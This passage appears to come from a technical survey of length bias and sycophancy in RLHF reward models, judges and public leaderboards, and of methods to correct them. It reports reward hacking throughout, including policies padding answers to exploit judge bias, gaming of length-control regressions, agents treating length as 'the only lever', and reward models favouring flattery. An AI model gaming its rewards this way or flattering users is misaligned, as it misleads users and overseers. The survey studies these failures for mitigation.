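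Zhao and colleagues instead fit the curve during training. They first train an ordinary, biased reward model, then a small network that predicts its rewards from answer length alone. After that, they alternate between the two every eight steps, updating the small network's curve and training the reward model to rank answers correctly while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with the curve's predictions.

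The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and was nearly flat afterwards, in some cases sloping down. A constant penalty per token fits that shape poorly. If it is large enough to cancel the bias among short answers, it will overcorrect long ones, whose extra tokens added little or no reward. Part of the steep rise may also reflect quality, since a 20-token answer often leaves something out, and a network that sees only length can't separate that part from the bias.

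The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. For the policy results below, Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to pick the preferred answer in 8,000 pairs, then trained Qwen on those choices with DPO at β = 0.1. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies with the starting model.

| Reward model | Accuracy, preferred longer | Accuracy, preferred shorter | Policy's win rate | Policy's tokens |
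|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 61.7% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 62.9% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63.2% | 244 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 174 |

The fitted curve gave the shortest answers and the highest win rate, even though the win rate was not adjusted for length. This is more convincing than a high win rate from long answers, because a judge biased toward length would have lowered the score. The ordering was the same on Gemma, but the fitted curve led ODIN by only 0.4 points. From the accuracies, we can estimate that the fitted-curve model picked the longer answer about 57% of the time, close to the raters' 58%, while the ordinary model did so about 65% of the time. Matching the raters is a sensible target only if they had no length bias.

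### Making rewards independent of length

Zero correlation is a weak requirement. A reward that rises up to 300 tokens and then falls equally fast can have zero correlation with length and still push every answer toward 300 tokens. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set a stricter requirement in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They start from a causal definition, under which a reward is free of length bias if changing only an answer's length would not change its score. Testing this directly would require a second version of each answer, and they point out that it is hard to cut a 100-token answer to 50 tokens without changing anything else.

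They settle for a consequence that they can check from ordinary data. Under their assumptions about how the data arise, a reward that meets the definition must be statistically independent of length. So they sort answers into 10, 20 or 30 groups by length and add a loss that grows with the difference between the groups' reward distributions:

```
loss = ranking loss + λ × (sum of differences between all pairs of groups)
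```

Maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two distributions, is zero only when they match completely, so it reflects their spread and shape as well as their averages. Independence is necessary but not sufficient for the causal definition to hold.

A "conditional" version applies the loss separately to preferred and rejected answers, which avoids some overcorrection. If good answers tend to be longer, long answers may still score higher overall, provided that length does not affect scores within either group.

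The length experiment is a useful comparison with KL tightening because it tested several KL weights with both ordinary and causal reward models. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with PPO at KL weights of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. For the ordinary reward, they combined these with two learning rates and seven length penalties (one of them zero), which produced 56 policies. The causal reward models had about as many runs. Plotted against length, the win scores from the causal runs were generally higher, as were the best scores at each length. Within the range tested, correcting the reward model worked better than a larger KL weight, a length penalty or a combination of the two.

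#### A test on sycophancy

Wang and colleagues also applied the method to sycophancy, correcting for the presence of a phrase instead of length. Each prompt contained a question, the correct answer presented as the user's guess, and a statement that the user wasn't sure. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred response in 80% of pairs and at the start of the rejected response in the other 20%. An ordinary reward model trained on this data should learn to reward the phrase itself, which the correction should prevent.

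After PPO, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary reward, 62.6% with the basic causal version and 19.8% with the conditional one.

The measure exaggerates differences, which makes the success look larger than it is. If every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, a score of 92.7% would mean that the policy uses it 99.85% of the time, and a score of 19.8% would mean 96.8% of the time. Real policies vary from prompt to prompt, so the true change was probably larger than this difference of about three percentage points, but we can't calculate it from these figures.

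More importantly, the user was right in every prompt, so agreeing was always correct, and the test measured only whether the policy agreed using a particular phrase. The test shows that the method can weaken a verbal habit that researchers have planted and labeled. It does not establish whether the method can stop a policy from endorsing false beliefs, which is harder because nobody labels which instances of agreement are bad.

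### Pairs that differ only in length

Language models have made it easier to produce versions of the same answer that differ in length. A developer can ask a language model to pad a concise answer or shorten a long one, then train the reward model to score both versions equally. The developer can also add pairs of equal length and different quality so that the reward model doesn't learn to ignore content too. The same technique extends to other unwanted features, as long as someone can describe the feature to the language model that rewrites the answers.

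Training a reward model to score an answer and its longer rewrite equally separates length from quality only if the rewrite changes nothing but the length. To make the padded answers for their test of length bias, Fein and colleagues told the model to add explanation, go through each step thoroughly and include more context. This doesn't help an adult who only wants the answer to a subtraction problem, but it might help a child learning to subtract. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn to ignore explanation along with padding.

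Fein and colleagues used their pairs to find and remove the signal for verbosity inside reward models that other developers had already trained. For each pair, they recorded the reward model's final internal activations h, a long list of numbers from which its head computes the score. They averaged the activations for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents verbosity, often called a linear probe. The edit removes whatever part of h lies along it:

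```
h_new = h − (p·h) × p
```

If the head is linear with weights v, the edit changes the reward by −(p·h)(v·p), where v·p is the weight the reward model gives to verbosity. The edit lowers the rewards of verbose answers when v·p is positive and raises them when it is negative. The same procedure can therefore correct a reward model that rewards length too much or too little, without the developer having to know which.

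### Overcorrection in recent reward models

That mattered because four of the five reward models they tested now penalized verbosity. The table shows how often each model scored a right answer to a grade-school math problem above a wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise right answer | Padded right answer | Padded, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
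| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The worst case was AllenAI-Llama-8B. It preferred the right answer 81% of the time when that answer was concise, but only 56% of the time when the same answer was padded, close to the 50% expected by chance. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major reward model leaderboard at the time, lost more than 7 percentage points. Some of the drop may be justified if the rewriting introduced mistakes. Otherwise, these models were scoring wrong answers above right ones because the right ones were wordy.

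The edit closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models but helped Skywork-Llama-8B only slightly. It left accuracy on concise answers nearly unchanged. DeBERTa had seemed to judge padded answers well only because it scored longer answers higher, and the edit removed this apparent skill. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with many kinds of prompt, average accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, with a slightly larger drop of 1.9 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

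On that broader benchmark, the same four newer models gave higher rewards to longer answers, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Such correlations are a poor guide to how much correction a reward model needs. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the edit raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 while improving accuracy on padded right answers by 19 points. Long answers on the benchmark may be better on average, or the correlation may come from differences between prompts. A developer who saw only the correlations would conclude that the models still had the old bias and would push harder against length, making the mathematics results worse.

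A correction sized for the average prompt will be too strong wherever the original bias was small. The curation of the newer models' training data may have introduced such a correction, and it would plausibly be too strong for arithmetic, where answers are short and checkable. Fein and colleagues didn't train policies on these reward models, so we don't know how much useful working a policy would drop to earn a higher reward. Raising β wouldn't fix this kind of reward, since it would also weaken the pressure toward right answers.

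### Why the same edit fails on sycophancy

Fein and colleagues applied the same approach to agreement with the user. They took multiple-choice questions from four datasets and added a line in which the user suggested an answer. They kept only questions that each reward model got right without a suggestion, so that uncertainty about the answer couldn't explain why a model favored a wrong suggestion. The table shows how often the model then favored the user's answer.

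| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The ideal is 0% in the first column of figures and 100% in the second. The newer models are clearly better than DeBERTa, which followed a user's wrong suggestions about as often as right ones. But even the best of them followed wrong suggestions on almost a quarter of the questions whose answers it could identify.

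The probe's direction came from contrasting responses that agreed with the user's suggestion with responses that didn't. Removing that direction often reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it also reduced agreement with correct ones. On the BigBench dataset, Skywork-Qwen-8B agreed with wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the edit and 16.0% after. On questions the model had got wrong by itself, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 57.0% of the time before the edit and 16.8% after. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on grade-school mathematics, the edit made both rates worse. Agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%, and the rate at which correct suggestions fixed the model's errors fell from 96% to 28%.

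They also tested whether a linear classifier could use the reward models' activations to tell agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for telling padded answers from concise ones. Most of these models had no clean "bad agreement" direction to remove.

Length is probably easier to separate from quality than sycophancy is, whatever the method, because we can make an answer longer without changing whether it is right. Once a user has suggested an answer, a response can't switch from agreeing to disagreeing without also changing its answer, and often whether it is right. A developer can instead keep the response fixed and change the user's stated opinion. An unbiased reward for "The answer is 7" should stay the same whether the user guessed 7 or 8, and training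 data can be built to teach the reward model this.

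## Judging with length held constant

Most of the win rates so far came from judges that may themselves favor long answers. Suppose two policies give equally good answers, but the judge's length bias lowers the shorter one's log-odds of winning by 0.5. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning, so zero means an even chance.) The shorter policy then wins only 38% of the time. A developer who shortened answers by raising β or penalizing length would measure a drop in helpfulness even though the answers were just as good.

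The error doesn't cancel when we compare the two remedies, because it lowers the score more for the remedy that shortens answers more. A KL penalty that leaves answers long, as it did in Singhal and Xu's RLCD experiment, therefore compares better than it should.

The simplest solution is to compare only answers of similar length. The ODIN frontier and Park and colleagues' experiment compared whole policies with similar average lengths. Matching individual answers is stricter, but it only works if the two policies' lengths overlap. If one nearly always writes 100 tokens and the other 300, few pairs remain, and those probably come from unusual prompts. A regression can use every comparison, but it requires assumptions about how length affects the judge.

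### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, built such a regression for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that a model's answer to each instruction is better than a baseline answer, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. To estimate what it would be if both answers had the same length, they model the judge's verdicts as

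```
log-odds of beating the baseline = model term
                                 + φ × tanh(length difference / s)
                                 + instruction term
```

The length difference is the model's length minus the baseline's, and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less, with a value of 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three. Each model has its own coefficient φ, which measures how much length affects the verdicts. The instruction term multiplies a difficulty score, which is the same for all models, by a measure of how strongly this model's results depend on difficulty.

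After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, calculate the win probability for each instruction, and average these probabilities to get the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose policy A writes answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Policy B, trained with a length correction, writes answers one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, with slightly better content than A's. φ is 1 for both policies, and the evaluation uses two instructions, with instruction terms of +0.5 and −0.5.

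| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Length term | +0.76 | −0.76 |
| First instruction | 74% | 48% |
| Second instruction | 52% | 26% |
| Raw win rate | 63% | 37% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 45% | 55% |

Removing the length term leaves policy A with log-odds of 0.3 and −0.7, or win probabilities of 57% and 33%, which average 45%. The length correction looks seriously harmful when judged by the raw win rate, but helpful when judged by the length-controlled win rate.

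Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a model could raise its win rate by writing more. They told several models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and the table shows how this changed their win rates.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
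| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo could gain 14 points over its own standard answers by writing more, and length control reduced this gain to less than 2 points. Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points from writing more, even with length control. Some of the remaining gain may reflect better answers, since a detailed answer can include something useful that the standard one left out.

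Length control also brought the benchmark closer to human opinion. Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a difference was modest (p = 0.07). Arena didn't adjust its own ranking for length at the time, so the result suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts depended on length more than people's did, but it doesn't show how much length bias the people had.

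The largest drops in rank were among open models that had been through preference training. One Mistral model, tuned with DPO and sampled with best-of-16, had a higher raw win rate than Claude 3 Opus (34.9% against 29.0%), but its answers were almost twice as long. With length controlled, its win rate fell to 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus's rose to 40.4%.

Whether a remedy appears to work can depend on whether the win rate is raw or length-controlled. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), a length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate in every language tested but slightly lowered the raw win rate in all of them except French. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of DPO without a length penalty produced answers about three times as long as GPT-4's and a raw win rate far above the length-controlled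 one. With a penalty, both win rates were about 50%.

### Style control in public rankings

Arena applies a similar adjustment to human votes. An ordinary Arena rating comes from a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model has one strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features of the answers to this regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, calls this style control. Each feature enters as

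```
(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)
```

rescaled to a common spread. A 20-token gap therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33 before rescaling) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena uses the same length coefficient for every model.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. A length advantage of one standard deviation raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, equivalent to about 43 rating points. By comparison, 34 points separated first and fifteenth place in the text ranking on November 22, 2026 (Arena, 2026). In the 2024 ranking, style control moved Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

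Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, *RSI Arena*, 2026). But in August 2025 Arena returned its search ranking to unadjusted ratings because style affected votes differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases in votes from a new kind of session. In those sessions, voters favored the answer on the left and answers from the developer of the model they had just been talking to.

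Other rankings have adopted the method, with differences in the features they control for. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes controls for length, formatting and loading time. In its data, answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The French government's Compar:IA ranking also controls for length and formatting by default. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent switched these controls off on the live site in July 2026, and GPT-5.3 fell from 1st place to 47th while Mistral Medium rose from 28th to 2nd.

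### What the adjustment removes

These regressions remove the part of the preference they attribute to length, including any of it that reflects content. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

Scale AI's control for loading time has the same problem. People tended to vote for answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they associated the wait with thoroughness. But models that reason before answering are also slower, and the reasoning may have improved some of their answers. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th.

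Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether controlled rankings are closer to measured ability. They adjusted 127,092 Compar:IA votes for formatting, length and features of language such as vocabulary, and 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation with that index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after controlling for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The difference between 0.72 and 0.70 could easily be chance. Voters may have rewarded real quality that came with length and style, or the index may leave out things that people value in a chat answer.

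This is consistent with the AlpacaEval result. In AlpacaEval, length control corrected a language model's verdicts, which developers may have been exploiting, and brought them closer to people's. The French study started from people's votes, and correcting them didn't bring them closer to benchmark scores.

A single length coefficient may also be wrong for much of the data. In the French votes, a one-standard-deviation length advantage raised the odds of winning by 45% among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones. A coefficient between these two effects would remove too little of the length effect among short answers and too much among long ones. But removing the whole effect among short answers would be a mistake if many of them were incomplete.

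Developers can also exploit the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost, but the regression could attribute those losses to length and predict much better results at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Discouraging large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. Another method, which averages the win rates on longer and shorter answers, was far more vulnerable, with a gain of about 41 points.

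A more ordinary way to get around length control is to use a feature that the regression omits. Each control covers one feature, and only after someone has identified it. In the French votes, vocabulary variety was more strongly associated with winning than length was, and it was nearly unrelated to length. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that newer models on Arena seemed more emotionally expressive, and they extended style control to emoji and sentiment.

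### Length-controlled judging as a training signal

Controlling for length when judging answers becomes a correction to the reward once the judge's verdicts are used to choose which answers to reward in training. The policy can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Dubois and colleagues suggest using their adjustment in RLHF. Subtracting the length term from the judge's log-odds would act as a length penalty that levels off. The penalty would grow by 0.76φ between equal length and one standard deviation longer, but by only about 0.03φ between two standard deviations and three. That is harmless if the judge's bias levels off in the same way. If it doesn't, a policy that already writes very long answers could add more padding with almost no further penalty.

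If the judge used in training isn't corrected for length but the one used in evaluation is, the model can be penalized for the longer answers it learned to give. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that DPO on preferences labeled by GPT-4o produced answers about 200 characters longer than DPO on pairs where the larger model's answer was always preferred. It suggests that AlpacaEval's length adjustment lowered the score of the model trained on GPT-4o's labels.

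In iterative DPO, developers can control length when they choose the training pairs. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, a judge or reward picks a winner and a loser, DPO trains on these pairs, and the new policy repeats the process. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) scores each answer by

```
β × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − α × length(y)
```

and takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the pair. It then searches for the α at which winners and losers have the same average length. This costs little because changing α only relabels the data. But an average over the whole dataset can hide opposite biases on different prompts, as ODIN's correlation can.

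*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tested training without length control. In this method, a model judges its own answers and then judges those judgments, to improve as a judge. When the selection of pairs ignored length, the policy became too verbose and its length-controlled win rate was lower. Length control didn't prevent other biases in the judge. After one round of training, the model almost always preferred whichever judgment gave the higher score, and its scores began to cluster near the top of the scale.

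*SERL* (2025) builds length matching into reinforcement learning. It compares a policy's answers with each other and rewards each answer by its win rate, counting only comparisons between answers of similar length. Shorter winning answers get an extra reward. An answer much longer than the rest of its batch would have few or no valid comparisons, so the method may not reliably reward the occasional long answer that a question needs.

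Answers might keep getting longer even if the judge had no length bias. *AIPO* (2024) suggests that part of the growth in iterative DPO comes from the training objective, which works poorly when the winning and losing answers are very similar. Answers written by the same policy often are.

Huang and colleagues studied optimization against human votes under style control. Ten AI agents each trained the same NVIDIA base model, and people compared the resulting models. Each agent then had three days to improve its model using the votes. The longer answer had won 72% of the decisive votes. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" and encouraged longer responses.

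The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. The model's style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's own assistant to 35 below, while its benchmark scores hardly changed. Answers of 61 tokens were probably too short for many questions, so people may have had good reason to prefer the longer ones. But we can't tell from the votes how much of the rise came from better answers and how much from length bias that the controls missed.

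GPT-6 Astra trained its model on the votes with a KL penalty toward the earlier version. The model's median answer length fell from 519 tokens to 305, and it remained about level with NVIDIA's assistant under style control. There was no matching run without the penalty, so we can't attribute either result to the penalty.

None of these judges controls for agreement with the user, and a flattering answer can be any length. Adding agreement to the regression would require measuring it in every answer and knowing when the user was right.

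## Training data that counters sycophancy

Developers who write their own training examples can know when the user is right, because they choose both the user's opinion and the claim it concerns. They can use the examples to train either the policy or the reward model, which affects whether the correction lasts through later training.

### What preference data rewards

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined human preferences as a possible cause of sycophancy. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these features predicted people's choices in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held equal, no single feature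 changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

Training can magnify even a six-point difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward lead of 0.24. If half of the reference policy's answers agree with the user, and agreement is independent of everything else that earns reward, the optimal policy π* at β = 0.1 agrees 92% of the time.

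Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. In each of 266 prompts, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates the bias toward agreement, because the plain corrections gave no details and the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers were also less reliable on the harder misconceptions, even though they were judging someone else's belief, so collecting more ratings from non-experts may not fix the reward model.

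Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on three forms of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy is praising a text more when the user says they like it.
- Answer sycophancy is changing a factual answer to suit the user's guess.
- Mimicry is repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet, without correcting it.

Best-of-N with up to 32 samples reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry, but feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. So the same reward model could make mimicry more or less common, depending on the optimization method, the starting policy and the prompts. Raising β would have helped in some cases and hurt in others, and it could not have removed the sycophancy already present when reinforcement learning began.

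A better reward greatly reduced sycophancy at the same KL budget. For the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers from a model prompted to be sycophantic. The Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal reward model that always scored truthful answers higher. They also inserted a user's request for truthful answers before the conversation that the reward model scored. This simple correction helped, but much less than the ideal reward model did.

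### Training the policy or the reward model

Suppose the reference policy endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model gives 1 extra point for doing so. Policy data could lower the reference rate to 5%, and reward data could remove the extra point. The table shows how often π* endorses the belief after preference training.

| New data | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 41% |
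| Policy data | 28% | 8% |
| Reward data | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 5% | 5% |

Policy data makes the reference policy less sycophantic. But the reward is still higher for agreement, so preference training brings much of the sycophancy back unless the KL penalty is tight. Policy data and a tight KL penalty therefore work well together, although the tight penalty also limits other improvements. Reward data prevents preference training from increasing sycophancy, but it leaves the reference policy's own sycophancy in place unless it also makes the reward model penalize agreement.

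Developers can also train the policy on such data after preference training, so that no later stage rewards agreement. Most of the experiments below did this or used models that had only been instruction-tuned. None followed training on this data with preference training on a biased reward, so the relapse from 5% to 28% in this example remains a prediction.

### Claims that are true or false whatever the user thinks

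Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, trained language models on examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the truth. They took labeled text from 17 public datasets, such as the sentence "this movie is great" with the label "positive sentiment", and turned each example into a true claim (the sentence is positive sentiment) or a false one (it is not). They then invented a user with a name, an age and a PhD, who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random and so was right about half the time. The target response agreed with true claims and disagreed with false ones.

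Before training, the researchers asked each model about the claims without the user's opinion and removed any claims it got wrong. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the target responses look random to it, and it may learn to guess whenever a user states an opinion. The 62B Flan-PaLM model behaved erratically on the main test without this filter and was almost perfect with it.

That test used 2,500 obviously wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt gave no opinion, every model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When a supposed mathematics professor endorsed the sums, the models tended to agree. After 1,000 steps of training, the models with 62 and 540 billion parameters again rejected almost all the sums, but the model with 8 billion agreed with every one. The filter may not have worked for the 8-billion-parameter model because it could have gotten many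 of the claims right by chance. On questions without a correct answer, such as political ones, all the models repeated the user's opinion less often after training, by 4.7% to 10.0%.

Every sum in the test was false, so a model that always disagreed would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues didn't test true sums because the models couldn't reliably recognize them even without a user's opinion. The balanced training data makes it unlikely that the models learned to always disagree, but the test couldn't have shown whether they did.

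### Adding flattery to the losing answer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, changed the data used to train the reward model. They started with comparisons in which neither answer had a given unwanted feature, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. The preferred answer stayed the same, so the new pair trained the reward model to disfavor the feature. They did this separately for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

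They evaluated four reward models on pairs of rewritten answers meant to differ in only one feature. Skew is how often the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often its choice differs from that of most human judges. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
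|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because it fell for vagueness and jargon. The reward models had preferred the longer version 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people. The new data lowered the models' rate to about 45%, so some length bias remained.

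For sycophancy, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models already chose the agreeable version less often than people did, and training on the new data made them choose it even less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this an overcorrection, although the interval is so wide that the data could also have reduced miscalibration. Human choices are also a doubtful standard for sycophancy, because Cheng and colleagues found that people rate sycophantic replies more highly. A reward model that differs from people may therefore be less biased.

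This way of building pairs makes overcorrection more likely because it adds agreeable language only to the rejected answers. None of the 500 new sycophancy pairs covers a case where the user is right and an agreeing answer should be preferred. The rewriting prompt also specified validation and mirroring of the user's language, which is closer to flattery than to endorsing a false claim. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize a warm tone but still reward a false answer in neutral language.

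### The same answer with and without the user's opinion

Consistency training avoids having to label claims as true or false. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. For output consistency, they first collected the model's answer y to a plain question. They then added a user's opinion to the question and trained the model to give the same answer by minimizing

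```
−ln π(y | question with the user's opinion)
```

The second version, activation consistency, makes the model's internal activations on the opinionated prompt match those on the plain one. It applies only to the text that the two prompts share at the end.

They also tried DPO, with the answer to the plain question as the winner and the answer to the opinionated question as the loser. Each cell below shows how often the model avoided a user's wrong suggestion on MMLU, followed by its MMLU accuracy without suggestions.

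| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9%, 61.0% | 67.8%, 81.4% | 86.0%, 90.3% |
| Output consistency | 61.7%, 61.6% | 79.5%, 82.3% | 89.2%, 89.1% |
| Activation consistency | 64.0%, 58.6% | 80.1%, 83.3% | 86.7%, 87.8% |
| DPO | 72.0%, 60.9% | 72.5%, 82.9% | 73.0%, 89.6% |

Both kinds of consistency training improved the Gemma models by 12 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already fairly resistant to sycophancy, and output consistency improved it by only 3 points. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic by 13 points, so preference pairs that favor the right behavior don't guarantee that a policy will learn it.

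Consistency training preserves a model's mistakes because it uses the model's own answers as targets. It can also strengthen existing bad behavior. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

### General ability and unfamiliar cues

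Training on data that counters sycophancy seems to do little harm to general ability if the data is recent and varied. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, scores on two broad benchmarks changed by between −1.6% and +0.6%, no worse than after the same amount of ordinary instruction tuning. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained scored about the same on a general benchmark as before. The clearest loss came from old data, when Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers written by the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

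These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and the one for reward models tests how they choose between answers. We therefore can't directly compare the losses on them with the fall in chat win rates when developers raise β.

Consistency training has less effect on forms of sycophancy that were not in the training data. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions with four kinds of consistency training. The four were Irpan and colleagues' two versions, a method that matches attention patterns, and rate matching, a reinforcement learning method from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). All four reduced how often the models followed the kind of suggestion used in training. The effect was smaller on five other kinds of misleading cue, such as a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation,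 and output consistency barely changed how often Llama followed them.

The training always put the user's suggestion before the question, and it could fail when the suggestion came elsewhere. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal activity removed less than a tenth of the models' errors from following wrong suggestions, and output consistency made Llama slightly worse than before training. Varying the position during training helped when the suggestion came at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit when the suggestion came at the beginning.

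They also trained the models for another 125 steps on ordinary instruction data to see whether the effect would last. The models followed wrong suggestions more often afterward, but so did models that had never had consistency training. For Gemma, the increases were about the same. This is mildly reassuring, but training on instruction data doesn't reward agreement as a biased reward model would.

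### When the user is right

A model should ignore the user's opinion only when that opinion carries no information. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives A a 60% probability, and the user says B. If users are right 80% of the time on such questions, the probability of A falls to 27%, so the model should switch to B, which a model that never changes its answer would fail to do. If the model had started at 95% for A, the probability would still be 83%, so it should keep its answer.

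Many tests can't detect this drawback because the user in them is always wrong, including the tests by Irpan and colleagues and those in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026). If the user is also always wrong in the training data, a policy can fit that data by avoiding whatever the user suggests.

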